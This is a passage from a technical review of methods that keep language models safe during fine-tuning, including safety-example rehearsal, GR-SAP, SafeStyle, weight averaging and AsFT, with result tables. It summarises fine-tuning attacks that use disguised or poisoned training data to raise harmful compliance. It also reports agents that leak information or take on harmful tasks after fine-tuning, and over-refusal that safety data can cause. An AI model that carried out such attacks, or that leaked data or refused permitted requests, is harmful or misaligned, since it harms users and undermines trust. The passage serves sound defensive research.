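|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | Obedient agent | 8.3% | 25.2% | 0.2% |
| PIQA | Instructions | 64.4% | 42.9% | 0.2% |
| PIQA | Both | 79.8% | 77.1% | 0.2% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | Both | 84.4% | 63.5% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Both | 51.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

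Rewritten examples also worked in small numbers. On PIQA, a 1% share of rewritten examples usually brought harmful compliance below 5%, while unmodified examples left it above 40% against the combined disguise even at a 50% share. The method also worked on GPT-3.5, where obedient-agent data had raised harmful compliance to 56.0%. Adding 10% unmodified safety examples lowered this to 23.9%, and adding 10% rewritten ones lowered it to zero. On data in the usual format, rewritten examples lowered Llama's accuracy by less than two points. They typically made the model refuse more harmless *XSTest* prompts than unmodified examples did, though fewer than the 78% the original model refused.

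Eiras and colleagues seem to have disguised the test requests in the same way as the training data, as an attacker would, so the rewritten refusals closely resembled the test. This fairly tests a defence against disguised attacks, but it doesn't show that an honest customer's task needs rewritten examples.

### Later tests of rewriting

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the seven ordinary tasks in their DataRx experiments. Rewriting random examples from Aegis lowered average harmful compliance from 7.5% to 6.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 13.8% to 9.6% for Qwen and from 37.8% to 30.1% for Mistral. Rewriting examples from BeaverTails lowered Llama's rate much more, from 59.2% to 20.5%. The rewriting model may have replaced some of the harmful answers in BeaverTails with refusals, so the change in format may explain little of that improvement.

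In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) found a case where format clearly matters. Models they fine-tuned on harmless instructions in one style, such as "Create a list to...", became especially likely to comply with harmful requests in that style. To prevent this, they used a method they call SafeStyle, which adds 50 safety examples, each containing the task's stock phrase, to 10,000 task examples. The table shows the change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmful compliance from its original level, in percentage points. In the first five rows, the test requests had the same style as the task data.

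| Task data | No safety examples | 50 ordinary examples | 50 rewritten by Eiras's method | 50 with the stock phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −2.2 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | +22.4 | −1.5 |
| News stories | +34.2 | +4.5 | +7.3 | −8.2 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | +8.6 | −8.6 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −8.4 |
| Dolly (mixed styles) | +41.6 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
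| Alpaca (mixed styles) | +4.8 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −4.9 |

Eiras and colleagues' method did about as well as leaving the examples unchanged. The stock phrase did better, particularly for poems and legal documents, perhaps because a free rewrite doesn't reliably reproduce the exact words the model associates with helpful answers. But on Dolly and Alpaca, which mix many styles, 50 ordinary examples kept Llama and Gemma at least as safe as before. They did the same for Qwen on Dolly, but on Alpaca Qwen became less safe by 4 points.

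Format can matter when all the task data have the same narrow style, but applying a template to a few dozen existing refusals can fix the problem. This takes some extra processing for each customer, but no new judgements about what is safe.

### Why the same examples work better on some tasks

In the DataRx experiments, randomly chosen Aegis examples worked much better on some of the seven tasks than on others. The table gives the percentage of harmful compliance without safety examples and with 1% Aegis examples.

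| Task | Llama, none | Llama, Aegis | Qwen, none | Qwen, Aegis | Mistral, none | Mistral, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 30.96 | 5.37 | 15.63 | 13.46 | 90.27 | 27.85 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 15.51 | 4.11 | 21.11 | 16.80 | 84.25 | 25.15 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 21.43 | 4.24 | 20.51 | 10.60 | 75.59 | 16.37 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 16.47 | 1.75 | 21.09 | 8.31 | 77.12 | 15.73 |
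| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 14.87 | 3.28 | 17.51 | 27.07 | 74.55 | 31.93 |
| Magicoder (code) | 28.48 | 21.75 | 20.67 | 3.19 | 81.92 | 80.71 |
| DocBlocks (translation) | 13.96 | 12.03 | 16.89 | 16.99 | 67.53 | 66.67 |

The examples did little for any model trained on translation, or for Llama and Mistral trained on code. The evidence that these tasks need their own safety data is inconsistent, though, because Qwen benefited more on code than on any other task. Qwen's result on code may be due to chance, since its rate was 12.92% even with the examples that DataRx selected.

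Format is also an unlikely explanation. Rewriting the Aegis examples in the style of the task left Llama's rate at 21.49% on code and 11.56% on translation, almost the same as without rewriting. It raised Qwen's rate on code from 3.19% to 18.60%.

The length of the task's answers may matter more, if every token counts equally in the loss. One hundred refusals of 30 tokens each make up 0.1% of the tokens when mixed with 10,000 programs of 300 tokens, but 5.7% when mixed with 10,000 multiple-choice answers of five tokens. Length can't be the whole explanation, because solutions to mathematics problems are also long and the Aegis examples worked well there for Llama and Mistral.

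More examples might therefore solve the problem without a task-specific dataset. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount only for mathematics, but Alssum and colleagues used a 5% safety budget on Python exercises, and all three of their methods that store safety examples kept harmful compliance below 1%. Better selection also helps, as the examples DataRx chose from Aegis lowered Llama's harmful compliance rate on code to 15.00%.

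### Similarity to the original alignment data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that models lose more of their safety when their original alignment data resemble the later task data, which seems to be evidence against matching safety data to the task.

The researchers trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on general conversations and on safe responses to BeaverTails prompts. Each alignment set contained either the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples most similar to a later task, the same number of the least similar, or a random sample. They measured similarity as the cosine between a model's hidden states at the end of each example. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on that task.

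| Alignment data | Harmful compliance after Alpaca | After Alpaca with 3% rehearsal | After dialogue summaries | After summaries with 3% rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most similar | 44.7% | 27.7% | 39.0% | 4.3% |
| 5,000 random | 41.3% | 23.0% | 36.7% | 3.3% |
| 5,000 least similar | 39.7% | 17.3% | 35.7% | 2.0% |
| All 7,774 | 32.3% | 21.7% | 29.7% | 2.7% |

Although some of these gaps are small enough to be noise, the least similar set did better than the most similar set in all 16 of the paper's comparisons between them on harmless tasks, which covered two model sizes and different defences. The largest gap was about 10 points.

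This doesn't contradict the results on style, because the similar examples came before fine-tuning, so nothing stopped the task data from later overwriting what the model had learned from them. In rehearsal, the model trains on safety examples and task data together, so a similar example can correct the model where the task data pull it away from refusal. The rehearsed examples in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* came from Bianchi and colleagues' general dataset, and the paper did not vary their similarity to the task data. They lowered harmful compliance in every row of the table.

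The paper recommends that providers keep a pool of aligned models and fine-tune the one whose alignment data least resemble the customer's data. But without rehearsal, the full alignment set did better than any subset in the table. A provider with one good general set would probably gain more from using all of it than from tailoring it to each task.

### Hazards that a general set leaves out

There is good evidence that one safety set can serve several different tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a single buffer of safety examples for code, German summaries and science questions, and Fang and colleagues used one generated set per model for five tasks, including medical exam questions. But both studies measured safety with general harmful requests. Their results show that models can keep refusing such requests after very different kinds of training, but not whether they avoid harms specific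 to medicine or code.

#### Medical advice

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer patients' questions. Its task data were about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors on a consultation website. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each reply for risks such as harmful advice, overconfident diagnosis and misinformation, and rated only 27.68% as relatively safe. The patients' questions were mostly ordinary ones, so a model would learn little about answering them well from examples of refusing requests about bombs and burglary.

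To make medical safety data, they had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 45,000 of the replies, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of these. They then fine-tuned two models on medical safety data mixed with 50,000 unscreened replies. In the table, "safe" is the percentage of responses on PatientSafetyBench that a judge model rated safe, and "medical score" measures answer quality on HealthBench.

| Share of training from safety data | Llama-3.1-8B safe | Llama medical score | Qwen3-8B safe | Qwen medical score |
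|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 19.9 | 69.7 | 33.5 |
| 25% | 42.7 | 20.5 | 71.9 | 33.9 |
| 50% | 55.6 | 21.3 | 78.5 | 34.2 |
| 75% | 64.2 | 20.1 | 82.6 | 33.2 |
| 100% | 74.7 | 19.8 | 86.3 | 33.0 |

A 25% share of safety examples helped Llama by less than five points, although 5% or less is often enough to preserve refusals. This is probably because the task data trained the model to give unsafe answers, much as poisoned data do. Correcting the task data seems better than adding safety examples. When both models were trained without any unscreened replies, their medical scores were less than a point lower than when they were trained only on unscreened replies.

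Shi and colleagues based their instructions for rewriting on the same five risk categories that PatientSafetyBench tests, so the benchmark favours their safety data. They also didn't compare those data with a general set of refusals. The experiment therefore shows that medical safety data help with medical hazards, but not how much of the benefit a general set would have provided.

Comparisons of published medical models don't show whether each task needs its own safety data either. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning lowered safety scores from 5.60 to 4.50 for Qwen3-8B and from 6.40 to 4.85 for Qwen3-32B. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that the rate of unsafe responses was 59.6 percentage points higher in UltraMedical, a Llama model, than in the model it started from. In Aloe-Beta, whose developers included medical safety data, the rate fell from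 59.7% to 23.9%. But Aloe-Beta started from a base model without safety alignment, so almost any safety data might have helped.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports nearly the opposite, with UltraMedical improving consistently and Aloe declining. These models differ in much more than their safety data, and the result evidently depends on the test.

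#### Images and tools

A text-only safety dataset misses some of the hazards for models that read images. A request to read out the details in a picture is harmless if the picture shows a street sign but harmful if it shows a stranger's bank card. In 2024, Yongshuo Zong and colleagues built VLGuard for such models. It has 3,000 images, 2,000 of them for training, and pairs some harmless images with harmful instructions. They found that mixing it into ordinary image-and-text fine-tuning made models safer with little or no loss of helpfulness. Although VLGuard is an additional dataset, it is small and can serve many image tasks.

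Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, can do harm without anyone asking them to. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of tool use. In a test where the model had an opportunity to leak information, it did so 4.6% of the time before fine-tuning and about 24% afterwards. Filtering the training data made no meaningful difference. The paper did not test rehearsal, but rehearsing refusals of harmful requests seems unlikely to help much when no one has requested the harmful action.

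Ordinary refusal examples may be more useful when a user does ask an agent to do something harmful. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that agents fine-tuned on harmless-looking data became willing to carry out harmful tasks, and that adding a suitable prefix to their responses made them refuse again. This suggests that the agents could still refuse and mainly needed the right opening, which rehearsal can also teach.

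*AgentAlign* (2025) takes the more laborious approach of building safety data specifically for agents. It turns patterns of harmful activity into concrete instructions in a simulated environment with tools, then checks that the instructions are valid. It generates refusals for harmful instructions and records of the agent carrying out harmless ones, so that the agent learns which instructions to carry out as well as which to refuse.

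In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, thousands of general safety examples did not reliably prevent a privacy failure. This is still the clearest evidence that general examples can miss a hazard, so a developer should test for the task's own hazards before deciding that a general set is enough.

### When the customer's policy is different

A safety set can also cover the right subject but give answers that are wrong for the model's users. Shi and colleagues criticize earlier medical tests for judging safety from a clinician's point of view. Their own criteria are for patients and include "unlicensed medical practice" as a risk. A hospital pharmacist may need an exact maximum dose from a model, while a service for the public may want the model to refer anyone who asks the same question to a doctor.

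Adding more general examples would make this problem worse, because each one would reinforce the unwanted answer. This is also the situation where, under the theorem by Chen and colleagues, rehearsal can reduce task performance, because the same prompts have different answers in the safety data and the task data.

The customer probably doesn't need a whole new dataset. Most businesses agree that a model should not help with bombs or burglary, so the customer can keep the examples that refuse such requests. It can then remove refusals that conflict with its policy and add helpful answers to sensitive requests that the policy allows. Experiments with look-alike prompts suggest that these answers would reduce unwanted refusals, but might also make the model somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests. None of the experiments described here tested a buffer edited in this way.

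### How much work a new set takes

Refusals are now cheap to write. Pham and colleagues paid less than a dollar for thousands of them. Eiras and colleagues warn that their method may require rewriting the whole safety dataset for each customer, but their own results suggest that far less rewriting is needed. For PIQA, it would be about 160 refusals, equal to 1% of the 16,113 training examples. SafeStyle needs only 50.

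Deciding whether the responses are right takes more work. Aegis and BeaverTails needed about three human labels or more for a typical example. Expert review is slower and harder to arrange. At one minute per response, the 25,000 responses that clinicians reviewed for Shi and colleagues' medical study would take about 417 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work. Reviewing 250 would take just over four hours, but the study doesn't show whether a set that small would have been enough.

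Shi and colleagues try to reduce this work by using reviewed examples to find good unreviewed ones. They give every candidate example $i$ a weight $w_i$ and look for the weights that make

$$L_{\text{reviewed}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

as small as possible. Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on candidate $i$, and $L_{\text{reviewed}}$ is the loss on the reviewed examples after training on the weighted candidates. An added penalty stops a few candidates from taking most of the weight. They kept the top 80% of 25,000 candidates. Llama trained on these gave safe responses 69.3% of the time, compared with 62.9% for a random 80% and 57.3% for all the candidates.

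Removing a random fifth of the data should not by itself make a model safer, so the 5.6-point gap between the last two figures suggests that the results are noisy. The method also used 25,000 reviewed examples to rank 25,000 unreviewed ones. Using only a few hundred reviewed examples would save much more labour, but Shi and colleagues did not test whether that would work as well.

The builder also has to check whether the safety examples overlap with the test requests, since a model can do well on requests it has effectively already seen. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado published the code and random seed for their buffer so others can check for overlap. Removing exact duplicates may not be enough. The safety examples that Eiras and colleagues rewrote and one of their two test sets both came from data published by Anthropic, so the two sets may be similar even if no question appears in both.

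Finally, the set needs maintenance because new tools bring new hazards, medical guidance changes, and a company may revise what it allows. Dividing the set by subject makes it easier to update, because an expert can recheck the answers about medicines without going through the refusals about weapons.

### Who does the work

A provider that sells fine-tuning can build one general safety set and use it for every customer, so its cost per customer is small. Because it sees the uploaded data, it can also automatically rewrite the safety examples to match the format of each customer's task. Eiras and colleagues point out that a malicious customer could write task examples that cause the rewriting model to produce harmful answers. The provider would then be adding poisoned examples itself, so it needs to check the rewritten examples.

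The customer is usually better placed than the provider to identify special hazards and decide on policy. The provider can't tell from a file of medical questions whether the users will be doctors or patients. Customers can also add safety examples themselves by including them in the file they upload. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model has to do all of this work, though they can start from a public dataset.

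Providers disclose little about whether they rehearse safety examples. When OpenAI introduced fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it described screening customers' data with its moderation tool and a system based on GPT-4, but did not mention adding safety examples. Eiras and colleagues later used disguised data to raise GPT-3.5's harmful compliance to 56.0%, so the safeguards at the time did not stop this attack. The results don't show whether those safeguards included rehearsal.

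## Generating safety examples, or doing without them

Rehearsal is harder because developers seldom release the data they used for safety alignment, even when they publish a model's weights. Of the four models in Fang and colleagues' GR-SAP experiments, only OLMo2 has public alignment data. Anyone who fine-tunes the other three has to use a public safety dataset, have the model write its own examples, or find a method that needs none.

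### How GR-SAP makes its examples

GR-SAP stands for Generative Replay for Safety Alignment Preservation. It is a modern form of pseudo-rehearsal, with artificial examples in place of the old data. Language models memorize parts of their training data, so Fang and colleagues try to get the model to write prompts and responses similar to those it saw during alignment. The method has five steps:

1. Tell the model that it once refused a request because of concerns about a certain kind of harm, such as theft, and ask it to repeat the request. Supply the first words of its reply as well, so that it continues by stating the request. Fang and colleagues do this 512 times for each of 38 kinds of harm, which gives 19,456 prompts.
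2. Send each prompt back to the same model as an ordinary user message and record the response.
3. Remove poor prompts. A small language model measures how predictable each one is, and the most and least predictable 5% go. So do near-duplicates and prompts that have little to do with their category.
4. Have a judge model, WildGuard, find the unsafe responses.
5. Send each prompt that got an unsafe response to the model again, followed by "The above request is harmful. Please refuse it." The new response replaces the old one.

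This takes about 13 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, and the same examples can serve for many tasks.

### Results with a tenth of the data

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on two sets of mathematics problems, two common-sense tasks and medical exam questions. At a mixing ratio of $r = 0.1$, the training data contained 717 to 1,024 safety examples. The table shows harmful compliance, averaged over the five tasks.

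| Safety examples | OLMo2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% |
| Original alignment data | 0.60% | not public |
| Generated by GR-SAP | 0.50% | 0.58% |

Generated examples also did better than either public dataset on Qwen2.5, where BeaverTails raised harmful compliance from 16.41% to 42.21%. On Mistral, the generated examples did about as well as Aegis.

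The OLMo2 column is the only direct comparison with real alignment data, and it is a weak test. OLMo2 complied with 0.60% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did very little damage for either kind of data to prevent. The gap between 0.50% and 0.60% is about the usual variation between runs. However, the generated data did as well as the original data even though the original data had an advantage, since it came partly from the WildGuard and WildJailbreak datasets, which also supplied some of the test requests.

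Llama 3 is more informative because it complied with 3.73% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and ended up considerably safer than that with GR-SAP. But WildGuard both picked out the responses to rewrite and judged the final models, so training could have taught the models to score well on WildGuard in particular. Fang and colleagues compared WildGuard with a second judge, Llama-Guard-3, only on the original models. The two judges ranked the models almost identically but gave different unsafe rates for Mistral (37.25% against 23.60%).

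Most task scores fell by less than one point. Mistral was an exception, as its accuracy became erratic. On WinoGrande, a common-sense task, its standard deviation between runs was 8.5 points with generated examples and 0.9 without any safety data, so at least one run probably went badly wrong. The standard deviation was 17 points with BeaverTails and 0.5 with Aegis.

### Rewriting does most of the work on Llama 3

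Fang and colleagues also trained on the generated data as it stood at different stages of preparation.

| Generated data | OLMo2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.55% | 5.91% |
| After filtering the prompts | 0.57% | 5.99% |
| After also removing unsafe responses | 0.55% | 4.99% |
| After rewriting unsafe responses instead | 0.50% | 0.58% |

Before they were rewritten, Llama 3's own safety examples barely reduced harmful compliance, from 6.28% with no safety examples to 5.99%. Filtering the prompts made no clear difference. Removing the unsafe responses helped only slightly, but rewriting them cut the rate by nine tenths.

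Forgetting alone therefore does not explain the Llama 3 result. If the model had only needed a reminder of its earlier behaviour, training on its unedited responses should have brought it back to about 3.73%, but it did not. The benefit came from new refusals of requests that the model had been answering, which corrected its earlier behaviour rather than preserving it. The DataRx experiments by Zhang and colleagues also found the most useful examples among such requests. OLMo2 gave few unsafe responses in the first place, and its unedited examples were enough.

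More generated data did not always help. Fang and colleagues tried mixing ratios from 0 to 0.3 and found that harmful compliance usually fell until the ratio reached about 0.1, then rose again. When Llama 3 was trained on the GSM8K mathematics problems, it complied with 0.86% of WildJailbreak requests at a ratio of 0.1 and 8.07% at 0.3. With the harder MATH problems, compliance rose from 0.62% to 4.54%. Both higher figures were still below the original model's 10.50%, but with GSM8K most of the improvement was lost.

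Fang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a large amount of generated text adds noise and shifts the model away from its aligned state. A developer who sees too little improvement at 10% should probably look at the examples before adding more.

### Do generated data match the original?

To justify using generated examples as a stand-in, Fang and colleagues split the difference between the two datasets into two parts:

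$$D_{KL}(C_s\,\|\,\hat C) = D_{KL}(D_s\,\|\,\hat D) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\big[D_{KL}(\mu_s(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

$C_s$ is the distribution of prompt-response pairs in the original alignment data, and $\hat C$ is the distribution of generated pairs. The first term on the right compares the original prompts $D_s$ with the generated prompts $\hat D$. The second compares the original responses $\mu_s$ with the model's own responses $P_\theta$ to the same prompts. $D_{KL}$ is zero when two distributions are identical.

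The equation holds for any two datasets, however different, so it supports GR-SAP only if both terms are small.

The evidence is mixed on how well generated prompts match the originals. Fang and colleagues compared datasets with MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1. OLMo2's generated prompts scored 0.455 against its original alignment prompts, closer than the best public dataset at 0.316 but still not a close match. The generated prompts probably include few harmless requests that look like attacks. OLMo2's alignment data has such requests, from WildJailbreak, but GR-SAP prompts the model only for requests it refused.

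The responses matched better, at 0.646 against 0.265 for the best public dataset. A good model should have learned to respond much as its alignment data do, so this is what one would expect. But a small second term does not guarantee safe responses. Suppose the alignment data refuse a certain request 99% of the time and the model refuses it 90% of the time. Counting only whether the response is a refusal, the divergence is

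$$0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.90} + 0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.10} \approx 0.07$$

This is close to zero, but the model gives the harmful answer ten times as often. Llama 3's results are consistent with this, since its unedited responses offered hardly any protection.

The equation also describes different data from what GR-SAP finally uses, because $P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the model's ordinary response, while the rewritten responses come from a model instructed to refuse. Fang and colleagues measured similarity only for OLMo2, before any filtering or rewriting. The claim is therefore reasonable as a comparison with public datasets for OLMo2, but it doesn't explain the largest improvement, which came from departing from the model's own behaviour.

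### What people still have to decide

GR-SAP automates the writing of safety examples, but people still set the policy behind them. They chose the 38 categories, which include terrorism and human trafficking but also insulting behaviour, copyright issues and controversial topics or politics. A publisher or a civics teacher might not want a model to refuse more requests about the last three. People also chose the judge model, whose harm classifications determine which responses the method replaces with refusals.

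One of Fang and colleagues' examples shows how much this matters. Llama 3 generated a request for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel, and then agreed to write it. The researchers present this response as harmful. If the judge also labels it harmful, the fine-tuned model learns to refuse such requests from novelists.

Fang and colleagues report harmful compliance and task accuracy but not over-refusal, which is a serious gap in the evidence. Experiments with similar data suggest that over-refusal could be high. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own refusals of requests for political manipulation. Unsafe responses on three general tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals of harmless *XSTest* prompts rose from 2% to 74%. They used no task data and trained for up to 12 passes, so GR-SAP's effect on over-refusal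 is probably milder.

Their experiments also suggest a remedy. In a version that included harmless prompts, the model refused 15.2% of *XSTest* prompts when other models had written the helpful answers and 5.2% when it had written them itself. They then added pairs of political prompts on the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. A developer who uses GR-SAP could add such prompts to the buffer with little extra work.

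López-Ávila and colleagues found another problem for the rewriting step, which is that a model told to refuse doesn't always do so. On the first attempt, 19.88% of their harmful prompts produced no refusal that the judge accepted. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20%. Dropping the failures would have removed the prompts the model most needed to train on, much as removing Llama 3's unsafe responses in GR-SAP wasted most of their value.

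### Why a model's own words may do less damage

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same instruction to refuse, but for reasoning models. Its harmful and harmless prompts come from an existing dataset, SafeChain. The model answers the harmless prompts normally and the harmful ones with the instruction to refuse, and a judge removes unsafe responses. Because the model isn't learning a new task, this is safety repair rather than rehearsal.

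Their theory explains why self-written examples should disturb a model less than text from elsewhere. For a given prompt, let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model's ordinary response $p$ passes the judge, and let $p^+$ be the distribution of its responses that pass. If a developer trains the model towards any distribution $r$ of passing responses, then

$$D_{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + D_{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

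The first part is unavoidable, and equals $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ if only a tenth of the model's responses pass. The second part is zero when $r$ is the model's own passing responses, and larger when the responses use another model's phrasing. Instructing the model to refuse also increases the second part somewhat, because the instruction changes which refusals are likely, but it avoids having to sample many responses to find one that passes. Lee and colleagues point out that a smaller divergence does not guarantee better performance.

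With self-generated data, Qwen3-1.7B's harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 52.7% to 28.7%. Refusals on *XSTest* rose only from 1.2% to 2.0%, and reasoning accuracy hardly changed (64.9% to 64.4%). Short, uniform refusals from the DirectRefusal dataset left harmful responses at 38.5% and raised *XSTest* refusals to 61.6%. Self-generated data therefore need not cause much over-refusal when they include harmless prompts, though the model still responded harmfully to over a quarter of the harmful requests.

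A model changes during training, so examples it wrote beforehand gradually stop resembling what it would write now. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) avoid this by having the model write new responses throughout training. A frozen copy of the model, given extra safety instructions, then guides it token by token. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than examples written in advance, especially in the smallest models. It also takes longer. In Lee and colleagues' test with Qwen3-0.6B, their fixed dataset came close to matching the results of this kind of training in much less time.

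*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that repeatedly training a model on its own harmless output can weaken its safety. For a model that goes through several rounds of fine-tuning, this is a reason to generate the buffer once, from the original aligned model, rather than again from each new version. This avoids feeding one round's mistakes into the next.

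### Averaging weights during training

Other methods try to limit the damage from fine-tuning without using safety examples. Learning without Forgetting is one, although it needs a copy of the aligned model. The three below change the weights, the task data or the loss. None of them supplies new refusals, so they depend on the model already being safe, and a developer still needs harmful requests to test whether they worked.

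Kim and colleagues keep a running average of the weights and use the averaged model at the end:

$$\theta_{\text{avg},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{avg},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after training step $t$, and $\eta$ sets how much of the old average to keep. The averaging is meant to smooth out abrupt changes and preserve some of the original model.

After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful compliance was 2.70% with averaging, 4.81% with uniform rehearsal and 15.96% with neither. A-GEM, which uses safety examples to correct each update, reduced it to 0.58%, but scored 3.81 out of 10 for general usefulness, compared with 4.33 for averaging and 4.46 for plain fine-tuning. A-GEM also did worse on harmless prompts framed as attacks, scoring 67.6 against 80.0 for averaging. Averaging therefore seems to avoid the usual increase in over-refusal.

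It offered much less protection against harmful prompts framed as attacks. Harmful compliance on WildJailbreak fell from 57.50% to 37.25% for Llama and from 83.10% to 70.55% for Qwen2.5-3B. The main comparison with rehearsal relies on crude keyword matching, but scoring by GPT-4o gave the same order. On a scale from 1 to 5, average harmfulness was 1.02 for averaging, 1.42 for rehearsal and 1.59 for plain fine-tuning.

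The size of the effect is hard to explain from the formula. In the experiments that varied $\eta$, the 2.70% result came at 0.25, though the description of the set-up gives $\eta$ as 0.1. Even at 0.25, the original weights contribute less than a millionth of the average after ten steps, so the averaged model is almost identical to the latest one. If training continues from the average each time, the formula only shortens every step by a quarter. Either change seems too small to remove five sixths of the harmful compliance, so the code may give the original weights a larger role than the formula does, which is worth checking before using the method.

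Averaging needs no safety data and no separate reference model, only the memory for a second set of weights. Too much averaging prevents learning. At $\eta = 0.4$, harmful compliance was zero but usefulness dropped to 3.29.

### Leaving out the most disruptive task examples

Because high-gradient task examples weaken refusals the most, Bach and colleagues leave them out. Their method selects examples within each batch:

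1. Compute the loss on every example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average. About 68% remain.
2. Compute the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the examples closest to the median, up to 20% of the original batch.

They tested this on a sequence of four harmless tasks. The table shows average harmful compliance over the sequence.

| Model | All examples | Random 20% | Selected 20% |
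|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Training on a fifth of the data is safer simply because it is less training, and the random column measures that effect. It accounts for nearly half of the improvement for Llama but only about a fifth for Qwen2.5, where most of the improvement came from the choice of examples. These shares are rough because the rates varied a great deal between stages and runs, especially for Llama.

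Discarding four fifths of the data caused almost no loss of task accuracy, which went from 59.1% to 60.9% for Qwen2.5 and from 46.5% to 46.4% for Llama. Discarding so much may not be necessary, since keeping 60% of the examples on Qwen3-4B gave 6.6% harmful compliance, about the same as keeping 20%. For all three models, keeping the examples with the smallest gradients was safer than keeping the middle ones, but accuracy was one or two points lower.

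Capping the size of the gradients was not a substitute, as it left Qwen2.5 at 31.2%. Which examples the model learns from seems to matter more than how much any one of them can change it. In Dolly, the high-gradient examples had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group. This suggests the method is limited when a customer's whole task is to produce one-word labels, because the median example will also have a very short answer and there may be no lower-gradient examples to choose.

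Selection needs no safety data or reference model, but Bach and colleagues report that it takes 51% more computation, much more than mixing in a few hundred refusals would add. Selection also left both larger models well above their starting rates of 2.1% and 3.2%. The comparison did not include rehearsal.

### Keeping updates in a safer direction

AsFT (Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning), from Yang and colleagues, uses the same difference between aligned and unaligned weights as SafeLoRA, but as the basis for a penalty during training. With $d = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}$, it minimizes

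$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|(I - C)\,\Delta W\|^2, \qquad C = d\,(d^\top d)^{-1} d^\top$$

$C\,\Delta W$ is the part of the weight change $\Delta W$ that lies along the alignment direction $d$. The penalty applies only to the rest, because models tolerated large movements along $d$ but quickly became unsafe when moved in directions that Yang and colleagues found by fine-tuning on harmful data.

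The tests of AsFT mainly used poisoned task data. With 10% harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful compliance, averaged over four tasks, was 35.5% after plain fine-tuning, 13.6% with uniform rehearsal and 6.9% with AsFT. Task scores averaged 63.1, 59.9 and 65.6, in the same order. On clean news-classification data, harmful compliance was only 2.4% after plain fine-tuning and 1.6% with either AsFT or rehearsal. The case for AsFT therefore rests mostly on poisoned data, where the safety examples also have to compete with harmful ones.

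Whether the direction explains the result is less clear. A model has so many weights that almost any update is nearly at right angles to any single direction. Yang and colleagues found a cosine similarity with $d$ of about 0.0006 for harmful updates and only about 0.0085 for random ones. If $d$ is treated as one long vector, the penalty applies to more than 99.99% of either update's squared length. AsFT would then work much like a penalty on moving the weights at all.

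A direct comparison with such a penalty would settle the matter. Kim and colleagues tried a plain penalty on Dolly, which lowered harmful compliance only from 15.96% to 14.42%. This is some evidence that the direction matters, but they used harmless data and a different training set-up, and the strength of the penalty may also have differed.

AsFT needs no safety examples, but it needs both the aligned model and its unaligned base version. Developers of open models often publish both. When the base version is missing, a variant estimates the dangerous directions from harmful data instead, so the developer still has to collect examples of what the model should not do. On news classification with 10% of the training data poisoned, averaged over five dataset sizes, the variant lowered harmful compliance from 14.8% to 9.0%, while standard AsFT lowered it to 3.2%.
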